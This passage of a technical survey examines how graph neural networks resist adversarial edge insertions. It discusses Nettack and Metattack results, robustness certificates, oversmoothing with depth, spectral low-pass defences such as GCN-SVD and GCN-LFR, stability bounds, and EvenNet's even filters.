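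GraphSAGE could in principle have learned to ignore neighbours, which would have made it an MLP and protected it from false edges, but it learns one set of weights for all nodes. On Cora, 80% of edges join papers of the same class, so weights that rely on neighbours work well for most of the training nodes, and the same weights apply to the few nodes under attack. The evasion results fit this explanation. GraphSAGE lost 38 points on Cora with weights trained on the clean graph, and only eight more when it was trained on the poisoned graph.

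Using a GNN is harder to justify on Pubmed because the edges were of little use for classifying these targets. The MLP scored 86.1% and the GCN scored 85.0% on the clean graph, and adversarial edges then lowered the GCN's accuracy by 79 points.

It is also unclear what counts as a mistake at such budgets. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) argues that changing enough edges can change a node's true class. It found that, for most nodes, the attacks researchers commonly allow include many graphs where this has happened. Every GNN it assessed could also be too robust, keeping its prediction after the true class had changed. If a paper's links help define its field, an MLP that keeps the old label may therefore be wrong. This objection is weaker in fraud detection, where an account's class depends on what its owner did, not on whom the owner later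 befriended.

### Guarantees against small changes

A model that withstands Nettack may still fail against another attack. Zhu and colleagues therefore computed robustness certificates, which guarantee that no change up to a given size can alter a prediction. Their method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the graph, randomly deleting each existing edge with 40% probability and adding each missing edge with 0.1% probability. The model classifies the node in every copy, and the majority class becomes the prediction. If the majority is large enough, changing a few edges in the original graph cannot change the prediction. This guarantee holds with 99% confidence.

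The table gives the average number of additions or deletions that the certificates cover on Cora, among correctly classified nodes.

| Model | Additions covered | Deletions covered | Accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.06 | 1.75 | 74.4% |
| GraphSAGE | 0.13 | 2.43 | 79.6% |
| CPGNN | 0.14 | 2.24 | 75.4% |
| H2GCN | 0.46 | 3.90 | 79.3% |
| APPNP | 1.86 | 8.52 | 72.0% |

All the models with separate aggregation beat the GCN, but only APPNP's certificates cover at least one added edge on average. An MLP's certificate would be unlimited because an MLP ignores the graph, so APPNP's lead again partly reflects how little it uses the graph.

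The random copies also differ greatly from the real graph. Cora has 2,485 nodes, so adding each missing edge with a probability of 0.1% gives each node about 2.5 random new neighbours, while only about 2.4 of its original four remain. A model that averages over neighbours is then averaging over a set that is half random. When Zhu and colleagues used random deletions alone, the GCN's overall certificate score was about the same as H2GCN's and slightly better than GraphSAGE's. So separate aggregation helps on Cora mainly against insertions, which are also what Nettack uses.

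The models rank differently under certificates than under attacks. CPGNN did better than H2GCN under Nettack but has much smaller certificates. Zhu and colleagues note that the attacks used far larger budgets than the certificates cover, and that smoothing produces a different classifier from the one attacked with Nettack. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that a successful attack exists. Bahi likewise describes current certificates as limited to modest budgets and restricted kinds of attack.

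### Depth and oversmoothing

Adding layers also increases smoothing, since each layer averages again and brings in nodes one step further away. If every node has four edges and the graph has no short loops, a two-layer network bases each prediction on 16 other nodes and a four-layer network on 160. Adding layers also lets a false edge affect more nodes. In a network that takes plain means, an edge added to this graph can change the predictions for 10 nodes if there are two layers and for 106 if there are four.

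Oversmoothing begins when the harm from shrinking the difference between classes outweighs the benefit of removing noise. Wu, Chen and colleagues analyse this on random graphs with two equally large classes. Each round of averaging multiplies the gap between the class averages by 2h − 1, where h is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. At h = 0.8, the gap is 60% of its original size after one round, 36% after two and 13% after four. The noise also falls, but only while each round brings in new nodes. In many real graphs, a few rounds reach almost every node. The noise then stops falling while the gap keeps shrinking, so performance can peak at a small number of layers.

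Their formula also shows how false edges and depth compound. Suppose an attacker adds cross-class edges equal to 20% of the existing ones, spread evenly over a graph with h = 0.8. Homophily drops to 0.67 and the factor 2h − 1 from 0.6 to 0.33. After one round, the gap is 56% of what it would have been without the attack. After two rounds it is 31%, and after four only 10%. (The extra neighbours also cancel a little more noise, which offsets a small part of this.)

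A self-weight limits the loss. With APPNP the gap never falls below

α / (α + 2(1 − α)(1 − h))

which is APPNP's response at the labels' average frequency, 2(1 − h). At h = 0.8 and α = 0.1 this is 0.22, however many rounds the model runs. But Wu, Chen and colleagues prove that returning to the node's own features also weakens denoising. In their experiments on synthetic graphs, APPNP held up better than plain averaging at large depths, but its best accuracy was lower on graphs that were large or had strongly separated classes. A self-weight thus has a price on clean graphs, as in the one-node calculation.

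Deep GNNs can fail for reasons other than oversmoothing. Wu, Chen and colleagues used Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed to compare networks that learn a weight matrix in every layer with networks that only average and then classify. Shallow networks of both kinds were about equally accurate, but beyond ten layers the networks with a weight matrix in every layer did much worse, which suggests that they are harder to train. *Graph Neural Networks Do Not Always Oversmooth* (2024) shows that a GCN can avoid oversmoothing altogether if its random weights have a large enough variance. The paper's theory covers very wide networks and includes a calculation for 4,000 layers.

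### Experiments on depth under attack

*On the Robustness of Graph Neural Diffusion to Topology Perturbations* (2022) reports the most direct measurements. It tests a model that spreads features along edges, much as heat diffuses, and varies the number of layers on Cora under an attack called SPEIT. One version of the model is limited in how much it can amplify a change in its input.

| Layers | Clean, no constraint | Attacked, no constraint | Clean, with constraint | Attacked, with constraint |
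|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 58.1% | 64.0% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 69.9% | 59.0% | 72.5% | 63.6% |
| 3 | 72.7% | 57.5% | 73.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 56.8% | 75.9% | 61.9% |

Without the constraint, going from one layer to four added nearly 12 points on the clean graph but nothing under attack, so the loss caused by the attack grew from 5 points to 18. With the constraint, the loss still grew from 5 points to 14. This matches the trade-off in the one-node calculation, although the results come from one graph and one attack.

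Results for ordinary GCNs are less consistent. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* compared GCNs with two, three and four layers on Cora after Metattack had changed 5% of the edges. Accuracy first rose with depth and then fell. When deeper networks were given more training data, accuracy rose with depth on all four graphs tested, and the paper concluded that deeper models are more robust if they have enough data. But more data also helped networks of a fixed depth, so this experiment can't separate the effects of depth and data.

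Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Edge Perturbation for Graph Neural Network in Graph Data Augmentation*, compared two-layer and eight-layer GNNs under four attacks. The deeper network was more accurate in almost half the cases, and Metattack did less damage to an eight-layer GCN than to a two-layer one. They suggest that some attacks lose their effect as networks get deeper. One possible reason is that Metattack computes its edges on a two-layer surrogate, which resembles an eight-layer network less closely. However, the 2024 robustness study found that, for smaller differences in depth, edges computed on a shallower GCN did more damage to a deeper one than edges computed on the deeper GCN itself. None of these experiments used a strong attack designed for deep networks, so the eight-layer GCN may be less robust than it appears.

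Two further studies suggest that depth makes networks more vulnerable, but to other kinds of tampering. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) computed guarantees against an attacker who changes training labels, not edges. The guarantees generally became weaker with depth, and skip connections made them as strong as a plain GCN's or stronger. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) changed edges at random. Removing up to 30% of them barely affected a GCN, but adding edges between clusters lowered its accuracy, which the paper attributes to oversmoothing as nodes take in more of the opposite cluster. A single layer would also lose some accuracy, because the first average already includes the wrong neighbours.

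*Exploring High-Order Structure for Robust Graph Structure Learning* (2022) takes the opposite view and proposes smoothing over wider neighbourhoods as a defence. Widening the average is not enough by itself, because it also includes the neighbours of false neighbours. If a node with four genuine neighbours gains two false ones, a third of its neighbours are false. Of the 26 nodes then within two steps, 10 (38%) are reached through the false edges. Wider neighbourhoods are more promising for checking edges. Two papers on the same subject often share several neighbours, while a false edge usually joins nodes that share none, so a model that gives more weight to pairs with many shared neighbours would give less weight to false edges.

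## Which frequencies edge changes move and how far outputs can shift

Adding or removing an edge changes I + Â and I − Â by equal and opposite amounts. But many models use filters with curved responses, such as APPNP's, which is steep at low frequencies and almost flat at high ones. For these models, the effect of an edge change depends on which frequencies it moves. Several defences are based on the claim that attacks mostly disturb high frequencies and leave low ones nearly intact.

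### How one edge shifts an eigenvalue

The calculation is simplest with the eigenvalues of Â. An eigenvalue μ of Â corresponds to the graph frequency λ = 1 − μ, so smooth signals have μ near 1 and alternating signals have μ near −1. Take an eigenvector of Â with length 1 and divide each node's entry by the square root of its degree. The result, x, satisfies Ax = μDx, where A has a 1 for every edge and D has the degrees on its diagonal. Multiplying by x once more gives

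μ = xᵀAx / xᵀDx

and the denominator is 1 on the original graph. An edge added between u and v puts a 1 in two entries of A and raises two degrees by one. With x held fixed, the numerator grows by 2x_u x_v and the denominator by x_u² + x_v². The eigenvector changes too, but a small change in an eigenvector has no first-order effect on this ratio. So, to first order,

change in μ ≈ 2x_u x_v − μ(x_u² + x_v²)

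Removing an edge reverses the sign. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) used an approximation of this kind to estimate the effect of every candidate edge without recomputing the spectrum each time.

Near μ = 1 the shift is about −(x_u − x_v)², and near μ = −1 it is about (x_u + x_v)². The table shows these shifts when the eigenvector has the same magnitude, s, at both nodes.

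| Signs at u and v | μ near 1 (low frequency) | μ = 0 | μ near −1 (high frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | 2s² | 4s² |
| Opposite | −4s² | −2s² | 0 |

A new edge therefore moves a low frequency if it joins nodes where a smooth eigenvector has different values, and a high frequency if it joins nodes where an alternating eigenvector has similar values. On a homophilic graph, smooth eigenvectors tend to follow the classes, so cross-class edges move the low frequencies. On a strongly heterophilic graph with two classes, the labels are mostly high-frequency, and same-class edges move those frequencies. In the middle of the spectrum, both kinds of edge shift frequencies equally, which is relevant to the mid-frequency filters in the next section.

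If all degrees are equal, adding a random edge moves low and high frequencies towards the middle of the spectrum at the same average rate. For every eigenvector except the smoothest, x_u x_v averages about zero over random pairs, so the average shift is −2μ times the mean of x². Any asymmetry between the two ends then has to come from the attacker's choice of edges.

These shifts are small on a large graph. Cora's degrees sum to about 10,000, so an eigenvector spread evenly over the graph has an s² of about 0.0001. One cross-class edge lowers its μ by at most 0.0004, and an attack that adds 5% to the edge count, about 250 edges, lowers it by up to 0.1. μ can shift much more for eigenvectors concentrated on a few nodes.

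### The low-rank defence

The first evidence that low frequencies are robust came from studying Nettack's attacks. In *All You Need Is Low (Rank)*, Entezari, Al-Sayouri and colleagues (2020) compared the singular value decomposition of A before and after attacks. This decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each weighted by a singular value. The attacks hardly changed the large singular values and mainly affected the small ones. Their defence, GCN-SVD, keeps only the pieces of the adjacency and feature matrices with the r largest singular values and trains a GCN on the result. On Citeseer it reduced Nettack's success rate from 98% to 36%. The GraphSAGE-SVD model of Zhu and colleagues, described in the previous section, uses the same kind of simplification.

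Entezari and colleagues attribute the result to the attack's small size. In their setting, Nettack makes d + 2 changes around a target with d edges. The changed entries form a star, whose largest singular value is √(d + 2), or about 2.4 for a target with four edges. If the graph's r-th singular value is larger than that, the defence should discard the attack. Fewer than 1% of nodes in Citeseer have more than 20 edges, so most attacks are small by this measure. The argument is approximate because decomposing the attacked graph mixes the star with the original structure.

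GCN-SVD is also not a low-pass filter. The singular values of a symmetric matrix are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so the largest ones can come from either end of the spectrum. For the ring of four nodes, A has the eigenvalues 2, 0, 0 and −2. Keeping the two largest singular values preserves both the constant signal and the alternating one, and removes the components with eigenvalue 0. A is also not normalised by degree. A single node with n edges guarantees a singular value of at least √n, so the components with the largest singular values partly reflect hubs rather than smooth variation between neighbours.

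Nettack alters the small singular values, but not all edge attacks do. Entezari and colleagues built LowBlow, which modifies Nettack's changes so that they alter the large singular values, and it fooled the GCN. LowBlow also changed the graph's degree distribution noticeably, and when they forced it to preserve that distribution, the changes moved back to the small singular values. Nettack rejects edits that distort the degree distribution, which may partly explain why its changes appear in the small singular values. A later defence paper, *Efficient Low-Rank GNN Defense Against Structural Attacks* (2023), extends the observation to Metattack and describes the large components as unperturbed.

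### The robust interval

Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, replaced this observation with a conditional claim about Â. They compare the first-order shifts that one edge causes in a high-frequency eigenvalue, μ_a, between −1 and 0, and a low-frequency eigenvalue, μ_b, between 0 and 1. Their first theorem requires

(x_u + x_v)² for the high-frequency eigenvector > (x_u − x_v)² for the low-frequency one

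which compares the shifts at the two ends of the spectrum. When this holds, the lowest frequencies can move less than the highest. Chang and colleagues point out that an edge which violates the condition can still hit low frequencies harder, and they conclude that GCN-SVD's justification is inaccurate.

Their second theorem drops this condition and defines a "robust interval" for μ_b. Write Δ_a for the shift in μ_a and use the low-frequency eigenvector for x_u and x_v. The interval contains every μ_b between 0 and 1 whose distance from

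2x_u x_v / (x_u² + x_v²)

is less than Δ_a / (x_u² + x_v²). The centre is the value of μ_b at which the edge would cause no shift at all. Multiplying out shows that μ_b lies in the interval exactly when its own shift is smaller than Δ_a, so the theorem restates the comparison and doesn't predict its outcome.

The interval also depends on the edge and on both eigenvectors, so a designer cannot keep one fixed band of frequencies. If the smooth eigenvector has equal values at u and v, the interval's centre is 1 and low frequencies are close to it. If they are equal and opposite, the centre is −1 and every low-frequency eigenvalue is more than 1 away from it. On the citation graphs, nearly all of Nettack's insertions join different classes, so the second, unfavourable case is the one to expect.

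### An assumption that no graph with edges satisfies

Chang and colleagues assume that the N eigenvectors form an orthonormal basis of non-negative vectors. Two non-negative vectors can be orthogonal only if no node has a positive value in both. With N vectors and N nodes, each vector must be non-zero at exactly one node. Â would then be a diagonal matrix, and since its diagonal is zero, the graph would have no edges.

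The assumption makes sense in its original setting. Oono and Suzuki (2019), in *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification*, study the signals that a GCN's output approaches as layers are added. Under their conditions, these signals distinguish nodes only by connected component and degree. They can be described using one non-negative vector per component, whose entries are proportional to the square root of the node's degree inside the component and zero outside. The other eigenvectors must have negative entries to be orthogonal to these.

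In the supplement to *Not All Low-Pass Filters are Robust in Graph Convolutional Networks*, the derivation of the shift formula does not use the assumption, but the proofs of both theorems use it to conclude that adding an edge always raises a negative eigenvalue. Replacing Δ_a with its absolute value would repair the interval for one edge, although the result would still be a restatement. The corollaries for several edges cannot be repaired so simply, because they also need the high-frequency shifts to have the same sign so that they cannot cancel.

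Chang and colleagues checked the interval numerically on five graphs, with 40 attacked nodes per graph. On average, about 40% of the lowest quarter of frequencies fell inside the interval. They present this as support for the theory, but about 60% of these low frequencies failed the robustness test.

### Two triangles and a second bridge

In an example graph of six nodes, nodes 1, 2 and 3 form one triangle, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and an edge joins 3 to 4. If each triangle is a class, the graph is homophilic, with six same-class edges and one cross-class edge. An attacker then adds a second cross-class edge, from 2 to 5.

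The signal that separates the triangles has the value a at nodes 1 and 2, b at node 3, and the corresponding negative values in the other triangle. On the original graph, Ax = μDx becomes

a + b = 2μa and 2a − b = 3μb

so 6μ² − μ − 3 = 0, and μ is 0.795 or −0.629. With μ = 0.795, a and b have the same sign, and the eigenvector is positive on one triangle and negative on the other. With μ = −0.629 they have opposite signs, and the eigenvector alternates within each triangle and across the bridge. The table lists all six eigenvalues in order.

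| μ before | μ after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.795 | 0.577 | −0.218 |
| −0.167 | 0 | +0.167 |
| −0.500 | −0.333 | +0.167 |
| −0.500 | −0.577 | −0.077 |
| −0.629 | −0.667 | −0.038 |

The eigenvalue associated with the communities moves furthest, almost six times as far as the most negative one. Only the eigenvalue 1 stays fixed. Because its x has the same value at every node, no edge change can move it, and it cannot help separate the classes.

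The first-order formula predicts shifts of −0.36 for the community eigenvalue and −0.02 for the most negative one. It ranks the two shifts correctly but gets their sizes wrong, because one edge is a large change to a graph with seven edges. Adding the edge also lowers the most negative eigenvalue, which the non-negativity assumption would rule out.

The ring of four nodes gives the opposite outcome. If its two classes alternate, the labels are at μ = −1. Joining two opposite nodes, which have the same class, moves that eigenvalue to −0.667 and leaves the eigenvalue at 1 unchanged. In both examples, the harmful edge moves the frequency that carries the labels, which is low in one graph and high in the other.

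### What GCN-LFR gains

Chang and colleagues also built a defence, GCN-LFR, which trains an ordinary GCN alongside an auxiliary network that shares its weight matrices. The auxiliary network's filter keeps only the lowest frequencies of the attacked graph and multiplies each by a learned number. The numbers are learned because computing the robust interval would require the clean graph. The researchers tune how much of the spectrum to keep for each dataset, between 5% and 50%. Each training step updates one of the two networks, chosen at random. Only the GCN makes predictions, using every frequency of the attacked graph.

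The defence therefore changes the weights but not the final filter. Its results are evidence about how to train on a poisoned graph, not about whether a low-pass filter with fixed weights resists false edges.

In the main test, Nettack changed one edge for each of 40 target nodes per graph, all of which the clean model had classified correctly. Coauthor CS links researchers who have written papers together, and Amazon Photo links products that customers buy together. GNNGuard is a defence that gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes.

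| Graph | No defence | GCN-SVD | GNNGuard | GCN-LFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 35.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Citeseer | 42.5% | 82.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Pubmed | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Coauthor CS | 65.0% | 72.5% | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Amazon Photo | 50.0% | 62.5% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

GCN-LFR more than doubles the GCN's accuracy on Cora, correctly classifying 18 more target nodes. Its leads over other defences are less certain because they come from single runs and amount to only a few nodes. On Cora, it beat GNNGuard by one node and GCN-SVD by four, with each node counting for 2.5 percentage points. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD beat GCN-LFR by two nodes.

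The gain against untargeted attacks is smaller, and the paper reports two different gains on Cora. In one comparison, after Metattack had changed 10% of the edges, the undefended GCN had 70.1% accuracy and GCN-LFR had 77.7%. In another comparison under an untargeted attack, they had 77.1% and 79.1%. On the heterophilic Chameleon graph, GCN-LFR raised the attacked GCN's accuracy from 39.5% to 44.6%, while GNNGuard reached 47.2%.

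Chang and colleagues used a variant of GCN-LFR to test more directly whether low frequencies make the defence work. In this variant, the auxiliary network used the eigenvalues of the attacked graph instead of learning a number for each low frequency. Under the untargeted attack, it scored lower than the undefended GCN on all five graphs, for example 72.6% against 77.1% on Cora. Restricting the auxiliary network to low frequencies was not enough, and the benefit depended on learning how much weight to give each one. Chang and colleagues left attacks designed against GCN-LFR itself to future work.

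### From eigenvalues to filter outputs

An eigenvalue's movement is only part of a filter's response to a new edge. Let v_i be the eigenvectors of L, with frequencies λ_i, and let ΔL be the change in L. The part of the input along v_j then changes the output along v_i, to first order, by

(v_iᵀ ΔL v_j) × (g(λ_i) − g(λ_j)) / (λ_i − λ_j)

When i and j are the same, the fraction is the slope of g at λ_i, and the term in front is the shift in that frequency. When they differ, the term in front measures how much the two eigenvectors mix, which affects the output only if the filter's response differs between the two frequencies. The fraction is always −1 for I + Â and 1 for I − Â, so all frequency shifts and eigenvector mixing count equally. For an MLP, the fraction is zero because the response is constant.

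The two triangles show how much the slope matters. When the attacker adds the second bridge, the community frequency rises from 0.205 to 0.423 and the highest frequency rises from 1.629 to 1.667. The table gives each filter's response at these frequencies. For simplicity, all the filters use the graph without self-loops.

| Filter | Community, before | Community, after | Highest, before | Highest, after |
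|---|---|---|---|---|
| (I + Â)/2 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Â² | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| APPNP, α = 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| APPNP, α = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| (I − Â)/2 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

APPNP loses 41% of its response to the community signal with a self-weight of 0.1 and 15% with a self-weight of 0.5. Two rounds of plain averaging lose 47%. The high-pass filter's response changes by 0.11, the same amount as for (I + Â)/2, but it rises. This matches the earlier finding that a cross-class edge can add class information to a high-pass output on a homophilic graph.

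The new edge rotates the community eigenvector by only about 9 degrees, but it rotates the highest-frequency eigenvector by about 31 degrees, even though that eigenvector's eigenvalue hardly changes. Comparing eigenvalues alone, as is done for the robust interval, therefore understates the new edge's effect on high frequencies.

### Stability and the shape of the response

Mathematicians have turned these effects into upper bounds on how far a filter's output can move. Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, start from filters whose response never changes faster than a constant C times the change in frequency, a property known as Lipschitz continuity. Suppose a change to the graph's matrix has operator norm ε, meaning that it turns a signal of length 1 into one of length at most ε. The filter then changes by at most

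C(1 + δ√N)ε

plus much smaller terms. N is the number of nodes, and δ measures the misalignment between the eigenvectors of the graph's matrix and those of the change. It can be as large as 8. For a graph of Cora's size, the factor in brackets can reach 400, so the guarantee may be very weak.

Their better-known result concerns edge changes proportional to the existing weights. In the simplest case, every edge weight is multiplied by 1 + ε. If the filter uses a matrix without degree normalisation, each eigenvalue λ then moves by ελ, so large eigenvalues move furthest. A narrow filter centred on a large eigenvalue will miss it after a small change. Gama and colleagues therefore require the filter's response g to satisfy |λg′(λ)| ≤ C, and call such filters "integral Lipschitz". The response can be steep near λ = 0 but must flatten at large λ.

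At high frequencies, a linear filter therefore can't both separate two nearby frequencies, which needs a steep response, and be stable, which needs a flat one. Gama and colleagues argue that a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can get around this limit by spreading part of a high-frequency signal to lower frequencies. On the ring of four nodes, for example, the ReLU added a constant component to the alternating signal. Stable filters in the next layer can then pick up the low-frequency part.

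In one experiment, graph neural networks predicted users' ratings of *Star Wars* from their ratings of other films. Networks trained with a penalty that favoured integral Lipschitz filters had outputs that changed less when the graph changed, and they were about as accurate as unrestricted networks on the original graph. The measured changes were well below the theoretical bounds.

This theory gives little reason to expect low frequencies to withstand adversarial edges. Gama and colleagues say they study estimation errors and graphs that change over time, not crafted attacks. Multiplying all edge weights by the same number doesn't change Â or L, since the degrees scale by the same factor. On the two triangles, the new bridge more than doubled the community frequency, where an integral Lipschitz filter may be steepest, while raising the highest frequency by about 2%.

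For example, APPNP's response is g(λ) = 1/(1 + cλ), where c = (1 − α)/α, so |λg′(λ)| = cλ/(1 + cλ)². This never exceeds 1/4 for any self-weight α, so by the integral Lipschitz criterion, heavy and light smoothing are equally stable. But on the two triangles, heavy smoothing lost far more of the community signal.

### Bounds from degrees and edge locations

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021) prove in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters* that the filter 1/(1 + cλ) changes by at most c times the operator norm of the change in L, where c is also the limit on the filter's slope. For APPNP, c is 9 at α = 0.1, 1 at α = 0.5 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. The bound grows as the self-weight α falls, in line with the trade-off in the previous section.

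For a polynomial filter Σ θ_k Â^k, the corresponding constant is Σ k|θ_k|. It equals 1 for one GCN layer and K for SGC with K rounds of averaging. The constant depends on the size of the weights but not their signs, so it is about 2 for GPR-GNN with either the low-pass weights (1/2)^k or the high-pass weights (−1/2)^k. On this measure, low-pass filters are no more stable than high-pass filters with weights of the same size.

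The other part of the bound is the size of E, the change in Â. The operator norm of E is at most the largest sum of absolute changes in any row. In the two-triangle example, this sum is 0.50, in the row for either endpoint of the new bridge, and the true norm is 0.37.

An earlier paper derived a simple formula for attacks that preserve every node's degree. Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, consider an attacker who deletes the edges u–v and u′–v′ and adds u–u′ and v–v′. For a GCN with self-loops, the norm of E is at most the largest value, over all nodes, of

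2R / √((d + 1)(δ + 1))

Here R is the number of rewirings at the node, d is its degree and δ is the smallest degree among the neighbours it loses or gains. One rewiring gives 0.40 among nodes with four edges and 0.03 among nodes with 77 edges, the average degree on FB100.

The 2021 paper extends the analysis to arbitrary additions and deletions. It finds that a filter is stable if the changed edges join high-degree nodes and do not cluster around any one node. A targeted attack instead concentrates its changes on one node, such as an account or a paper, that often has few edges. The full bound also assumes that no node near the changes doubles its degree, which excludes the common budget that lets an attacker add as many edges as the target already has. All these results treat the filter as fixed, so they apply to evasion attacks but not to poisoning.

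Such bounds hold for every signal, so they can be far too loose for a real one. In the earlier graph where every node has four edges, joining two unconnected nodes gives a row sum of 0.31. For a signal that labels 2,485 nodes +1 or −1 by class, the resulting bound on the sum of squared output changes is about 232. If the new edge joins two classes and each endpoint's existing neighbours share its class, the actual sum is 0.19. The worst-case signal is concentrated on a few nodes near the new edge, whereas a class signal is spread over the whole graph.

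Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, whose trace formula for the expected change appeared earlier, address this by including the correlations between nodes' features. Their analysis shows that edits can reinforce one another. Suppose every node's value is +1 or −1 and the filter is A, which sums the neighbours' values. If two added edges share no node, the squared changes in the output sum to 4. If both edges start at the same node, the sum is 6 when they lead to nodes with equal values and 2 when those nodes have opposite values. An attacker can therefore cause a larger change by linking a target to several nodes with similar features. A measure based only on degrees would miss this effect.

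### Large output changes and wrong predictions

None of these bounds guarantees correct predictions. A filter that returns zero for every node is perfectly stable but useless, and a stable model's predictions can be consistently wrong. Even when a prediction is correct, how easily it can be flipped depends on the node's margin. If the true class leads by m, a change in the node's scores can flip the prediction only if its Euclidean length is at least m/√2. A small total change can be enough to flip one node with a small margin, while a large total change may flip none if it affects nodes with large margins or moves their scores in a harmless direction.

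Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities on Cora after changing 1,000 edges. They used a simplified version of GIN, a network that sums neighbours' vectors without dividing by the degree.

| How the edges were chosen | Change in output | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 74.9% |
| At random | 974 | 71.8% |
| To maximise the worst-case change | 16,901 | 73.8% |
| To maximise the expected change | 43,565 | 56.7% |

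The worst-case method moved the outputs 17 times as far as random edges did but reduced accuracy no more than they did. Maximising the expected output change did cause many errors, so output changes matter, but their size alone is a poor guide to how many predictions will flip.

Attacks that use the graph's spectrum also test which edge changes matter. *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance* (2021) introduces SPAC, which searches for the edge changes that most alter a graph's spectral filters. SPAC does not distinguish harmful spectral changes from harmless ones, although its objective can be added to attacks that have access to the victim model.

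*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) instead injects new nodes after training and connects them to existing nodes with weighted edges. It sets the weights using the main eigenvector of ZZᵀ, where Z is the model's outputs. For a two-layer SGC, applying the same method to XW, the features multiplied by the learned matrix, changes the output most, but the attacker must know W. Using Z avoids this requirement but weakens the attack. On Cora, injecting 10% more nodes with Z-based weights lowered SGC's accuracy by 58.7 percentage points, from 86.9%. With weights from the main eigenvector of the graph's own adjacency matrix, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points.

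Random weights caused a drop of 56.4 points, almost as much as the weights computed from Z. The experiment therefore shows that the graph's leading eigenvector is a poor guide to damage, but gives little evidence that precise alignment with the direction in Z is needed at this budget. At half the budget the difference was clearer, with a drop of 41.6 points for the weights computed from Z and 33.3 for random weights.

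Degree normalisation limited these attacks. With ordinary normalisation, two injected nodes had almost no effect. When Kohli and Sikdar let the attacker write directly into the normalised matrix, so that the model did not rescale the new weights, two nodes cut accuracy by 59.2 points.

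## Filters that respond alike to agreeing and disagreeing neighbours

Two defences, EvenNet by Lei and colleagues and the basic form of Mid-GCN by Huang and colleagues, both use even filters, which respond equally at a frequency λ and at its mirror image 2 − λ. Their choices of frequency seem to contradict each other, because EvenNet keeps low and high frequencies and suppresses the middle ones, which Mid-GCN keeps.

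### An enemy's enemy

EvenNet starts from an MLP's output H, as GPR-GNN does, but it uses only even powers of Â:

Z = w₀H + w₁Â²H + w₂Â⁴H + …

Training sets the weights w. The power Â² has the response (1 − λ)², which is the same at λ and 2 − λ, and the responses of all other even powers have this symmetry too. EvenNet leaves out the GCN's self-loops, which would bring back odd powers, as the term 2A in (A + I)² = A² + 2A + I shows.

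The idea comes from balance theory, which concerns networks of friends and enemies. A friend's friend is a friend, and so is an enemy's enemy. A node should therefore tend to share its class with nodes two steps away, whether edges usually join similar or dissimilar nodes.

To see how strong this tendency is, take two equally large classes and suppose that each step along an edge stays within the same class with probability h, independently of the other steps. A two-step walk ends in the class where it began if both steps stay in the class or both leave it:

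two-hop agreement = h² + (1 − h)² = ½ + ½(2h − 1)²

| h | One-hop agreement | Two-hop agreement | Four-hop agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

Reversing homophily (h) from 0.8 to 0.2 leaves two-hop agreement at 0.68, so an even filter can still work. It cannot work at h = 0.5, because two-hop agreement is then also 0.5 and nodes two steps away provide no information about a node's class.

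An attack on a homophilic graph usually pushes h down towards the random level, and two-hop agreement is not especially stable over that range. It falls by 0.14 when h falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and it falls more slowly than h only when h is below 0.75. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* summarises the case for EvenNet by saying that odd-hop neighbours introduce noise in homophilic graphs. The formula doesn't support this, because at h = 0.8 direct neighbours agree more often than nodes two steps away.

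The argument is also weaker with more classes. If there are C equally large classes and cross-class edges are spread evenly among them, two-hop agreement is h² + (1 − h)²/(C − 1). With seven classes and h = 0, this is 16.7%, barely above the 14.3% expected by chance, so most two-hop neighbours still belong to a different class.

### What the proofs assume

Lei and colleagues prove that, with two classes, dropping a filter's odd powers does not lower its average performance and makes that performance vary less. Performance here means how well the filtered graph links nodes of the same class. The proof assumes that h is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, so homophilic and heterophilic graphs balance out and odd-hop neighbours agree half the time on average. If h were instead uniform between 0.5 and 1, direct neighbours would agree 75% of the time on average and two-hop neighbours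 67%. Ignoring direct neighbours would therefore lose information when a graph is known to be homophilic.

Another of their results compares two rings, each with an even number of nodes. The classes alternate around one ring, so h = 0, while all nodes in the other belong to one class, so h = 1. The loss is the squared distance between the label signal and the filtered features, after scaling both to length 1. It is 0 for a perfect match and 2 if the two are unrelated. The loss can be equal on the two rings only if g(0) = g(2).

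Every even filter meets this condition, but an even filter can still be inaccurate. The labels are entirely at frequency 2 on one ring and at frequency 0 on the other. A filter with g(0) = g(2) = 0 erases them on both rings and has a loss of 2 on each.

### Training on one pattern and testing on the opposite

Lei and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic graphs with 3,000 nodes, two classes and about five edges per node. A parameter φ sets how much information the edges carry and whether they tend to join nodes of the same class or of different classes. h is 0.92 at φ = 0.75 and 0.08 at φ = −0.75, but two-hop agreement is 0.85 at both. They trained each model on one graph and used it to classify the nodes of another.

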